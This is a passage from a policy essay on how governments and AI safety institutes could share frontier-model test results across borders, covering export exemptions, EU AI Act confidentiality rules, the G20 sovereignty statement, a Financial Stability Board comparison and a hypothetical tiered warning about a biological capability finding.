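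The Commerce Department could address most of these problems with a standing exemption for named government institutes, covering model access, results and transcripts. Its June waiver for a list of American organisations is a precedent. Lutnick justified the waiver by saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department could put AISI and Canada's institute on a similar list before the next emergency. American rules already waive licences for some exports to the agencies of friendly governments, including Britain's.

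A public rule would be better than another private letter. Mayer Brown suggests the department could use a temporary category in the export rules to publish the technical features of the models that concern it. Developers and allies would then know in advance which models need a licence and which institutes are exempt.

Such an exemption would probably have let AISI keep legal access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although Anthropic would still have needed a way to restore access for AISI alone. It would not have helped in September, when the White House simply asked developers to hold models back. The department could also withdraw the exemption as easily as it granted it, unless a binding agreement required notice.

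### Where Europe can compel and others must ask

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains.

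The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. This wording is a problem for a testing agreement because AISI and CAISI are not regulators, and the House bill would expressly deny CAISI regulatory power. Even after the governments had signed an arrangement, lawyers could dispute whether either institute qualifies.

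Sharing in the other direction is difficult for a different reason. If AISI gave the Commission the results of a voluntary test, the Commission might use them in an investigation of the developer that had agreed to the test. Other companies might then stop cooperating with AISI.

Mutual recognition could partly solve this problem if the developer itself submitted AISI's or CAISI's report to the Commission, because neither institute would then break a confidence. But developers would be more willing to submit favourable reports than unfavourable ones. The Commission could probably use its powers to demand an unfavourable report from the developer, which would revive the fear that voluntary tests lead to fines. The standard consent clause could not remove that fear unless the EU agreed not to use such reports in enforcement, and a regulator seems unlikely to give up evidence of a serious danger.

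American law may move closer to Europe's. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish reports on their models' risks and hire a licensed outside auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would certify the auditors, who would check whether a company had met its transparency duties. As a result, their reports would be easier to exchange than test results but would reveal less about what a model can do.

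In the meantime, the EU can exchange methods through the Network without using its legal powers or breaking its duty of confidentiality. A formal agreement that covered the EU would be most realistic if it started with exchanging methods and added warnings of serious incidents.

### The G20's sentence on sovereignty

The US hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. As the meeting opened, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had said Washington would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

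The G20 ministers did not go as far as Washington wanted. Their statement (G20, 2026) called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions. It neither endorsed nor ruled out new institutions. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) repeat the sentence on sovereignty and also promote "voluntary international cooperation" and the sharing of good practice.

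A government that dislikes a treaty can cite these texts on national sovereignty, and one that wants joint testing can cite the ministers' encouragement to "advance measurement science for AI". The passage on reducing "duplicative testing" is about using AI to compare product standards between trading partners, so it supports joint testing less than it seems to. The ministers also affirmed that consumers would decide through market competition which AI models best met their needs, which gives little support to government tests before release.

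G20 members agreed to the innovation ministers' consensus statement partly because it left each of them free to follow its own policy. Lutnick called the agreement a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). China's vice-minister of commerce told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The statement is not binding, but American officials will probably quote it when Britain seeks G20 support for its Manchester Compact in 2027.

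The US accepts some international cooperation. It belongs to the Network and has agreed to an incident channel with China, although it did not sign the Paris Call. It seems to object most to bodies that could oversee American companies, which leaves room for organisations that only help governments work together.

### A small secretariat

A secretariat of perhaps a dozen people could do this without writing rules or testing models. It would keep a current list of contacts in each country, maintain agreed definitions of terms like "access", record which version of a test each institute used, and follow up on overdue requests for consent. It would not hold transcripts, secret questions or model weights, so a leak from its offices would do little damage.

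Britain already coordinates the Network, so members could build on that role by lending staff and sharing the cost. This would also address the American objection to new institutions better than a separate headquarters would. But Britain should not control the agenda, or the United States might distrust the coordinating office.

The main benefit of a permanent secretariat would be continuity. Keir Starmer represented Britain at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, but by September Andy Burnham was prime minister. AISI moved to a different ministry that summer, and CAISI lost two directors within months. Permanent staff could keep technical exchanges going through such changes, but they could not stop a government from leaving the group. A secretariat that relied on voluntary contributions could also quickly lose its funding if members lost interest.

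### How the Financial Stability Board works without a treaty

At Evian, Mark Carney likened Altman's proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official quoted by Semafor. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the EU and 24 countries, including China and the US, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The board decides by consensus and has a few dozen staff in Basel, and its charter creates no legal obligations.

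The Financial Stability Board has no legal powers of its own, but it gets results by working through national authorities that do. After the 2008 crisis, governments wanted large banks to be able to fail without taxpayers' money. In 2015 the board published a standard under which the world's most important banks should hold enough shares and debt to absorb heavy losses. The minimum was 16 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent from 2022, with more time for banks in emerging economies. National authorities then wrote the standard into their own rules, and the board published reports on each country's progress. A country that falls behind faces awkward questions from other regulators and from investors, who may decide that its banks are riskier.

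The board also has six regional groups, where about 70 jurisdictions outside its core membership can discuss its work and give their views but don't take part in its decisions. An AI forum could copy this by holding regular reviews among countries that test models and setting up regional groups for those that don't.

But the comparison fails on enforcement, which matters most. Regulators in the board's member countries can make banks obey the rules the members agree on. AISI and CAISI would still have to ask developers for permission, even if an AI forum agreed that every frontier model needed a government test. Peer pressure would also be uneven. Many of the board's members have large international banks that want to do business in the other members' markets, so they have something to lose by ignoring an agreement. Almost all frontier developers are in the US or China, and countries such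 as Kenya or Italy could do little to pressure either.

The financial standards were also slow. The rule on absorbing losses took more than six years to go from publication to full effect, and over a similar period an AI standard would have to cover many generations of models. The Basel Committee, whose bank capital rules Brookings recommends as a template, was founded by central bankers in 1974 and didn't agree on its first common capital rule until 1988. An AI standard faces the further difficulty that governments still disagree about how to measure what a model can do, whereas the committee could count a bank's capital.

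Secrecy would also be a problem, because the board can publish a bank rule in full, whereas an AI forum might have to keep its most important findings from some members. The comparison therefore doesn't support a forum that approves models or handles dangerous results. The existing board could already take on a small part of the work, since its chair told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability, as Stan reported.

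### A biological finding in three tiers

Suppose the US, Britain and several allies have adopted the three tiers, the standard consent clause and the export exemption. AISI is testing an unreleased American model with its safeguards off. It finds that the model is much better than earlier models at helping people without specialist training do work that could contribute to a biological weapon. The timings in this example are invented.

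| When | Who learns | What they learn | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The developer | Everything it needs to fix the problem | Britain's |
| Day 2 | CAISI | Full results, with transcripts on a secure system | The developer's, given in its contract, and Britain's |
| Day 6 | Named officials in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan | The general kind of danger, the testers' confidence, the state of the safeguards and possible protective steps | The developer's, given in its contract; Britain's; and America's for anything from CAISI |
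| Day 30, at release | The rest of the Network, then the public | A short summary of the finding and of what the developer changed | The developer's for publication, and both governments' |

On the first day, AISI moves the transcripts to a system that only a few vetted people can open. It also tells the developer immediately, because only the developer can fix the model. The next day it tells CAISI, which runs its own test instead of relying on AISI's score. The second test is worth the delay because a grading error could needlessly alarm several governments. CAISI confirms the finding on the fifth day.

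The middle tier then gets a one-page warning with no prompts, transcripts or laboratory details. The developer sees a draft first and can remove trade secrets, but cannot stop the warning. AISI sends its finding as a British document and CAISI sends its confirmation as a separate American one, so the finding can still go out if Washington is slow to approve the confirmation. Officials in Tokyo or Berlin cannot check the result themselves, but they can alert their biosecurity experts, ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and ask the developer what it plans to do before release.

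Over the next three weeks, the developer strengthens its safeguards and AISI tries to get past them. If the safeguards still fail, AISI can advise the developer to delay the release but can't require it. On the day of release, the outer tier learns that the model had a worrying biological capability, that the developer strengthened its safeguards, and roughly how much effort testers needed to defeat them.

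The timetable would have to change if the model were already on sale. AISI would use the emergency part of the clause to warn the middle tier on the first day. The outer tier would also need an early warning, because an outbreak could reach Kenya as easily as Canada. That warning could name the product and recommend precautions, but AISI might have to delay it for a few hours until the developer had restricted the model, to avoid alerting attackers first. If the developer had published the weights, AISI would not need a contract to test the model or share its results. But the developer could not recall the copies, so governments would have to rely on precautions outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders.

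The scheme is weakest if the US government objects to the warning. The government could withhold CAISI's confirmation, but it would have no claim to secrecy over a finding that AISI had made itself. It could also ask the developer to keep its next model from AISI, as it did in September 2026. British officials would have to weigh that risk before warning anyone else.
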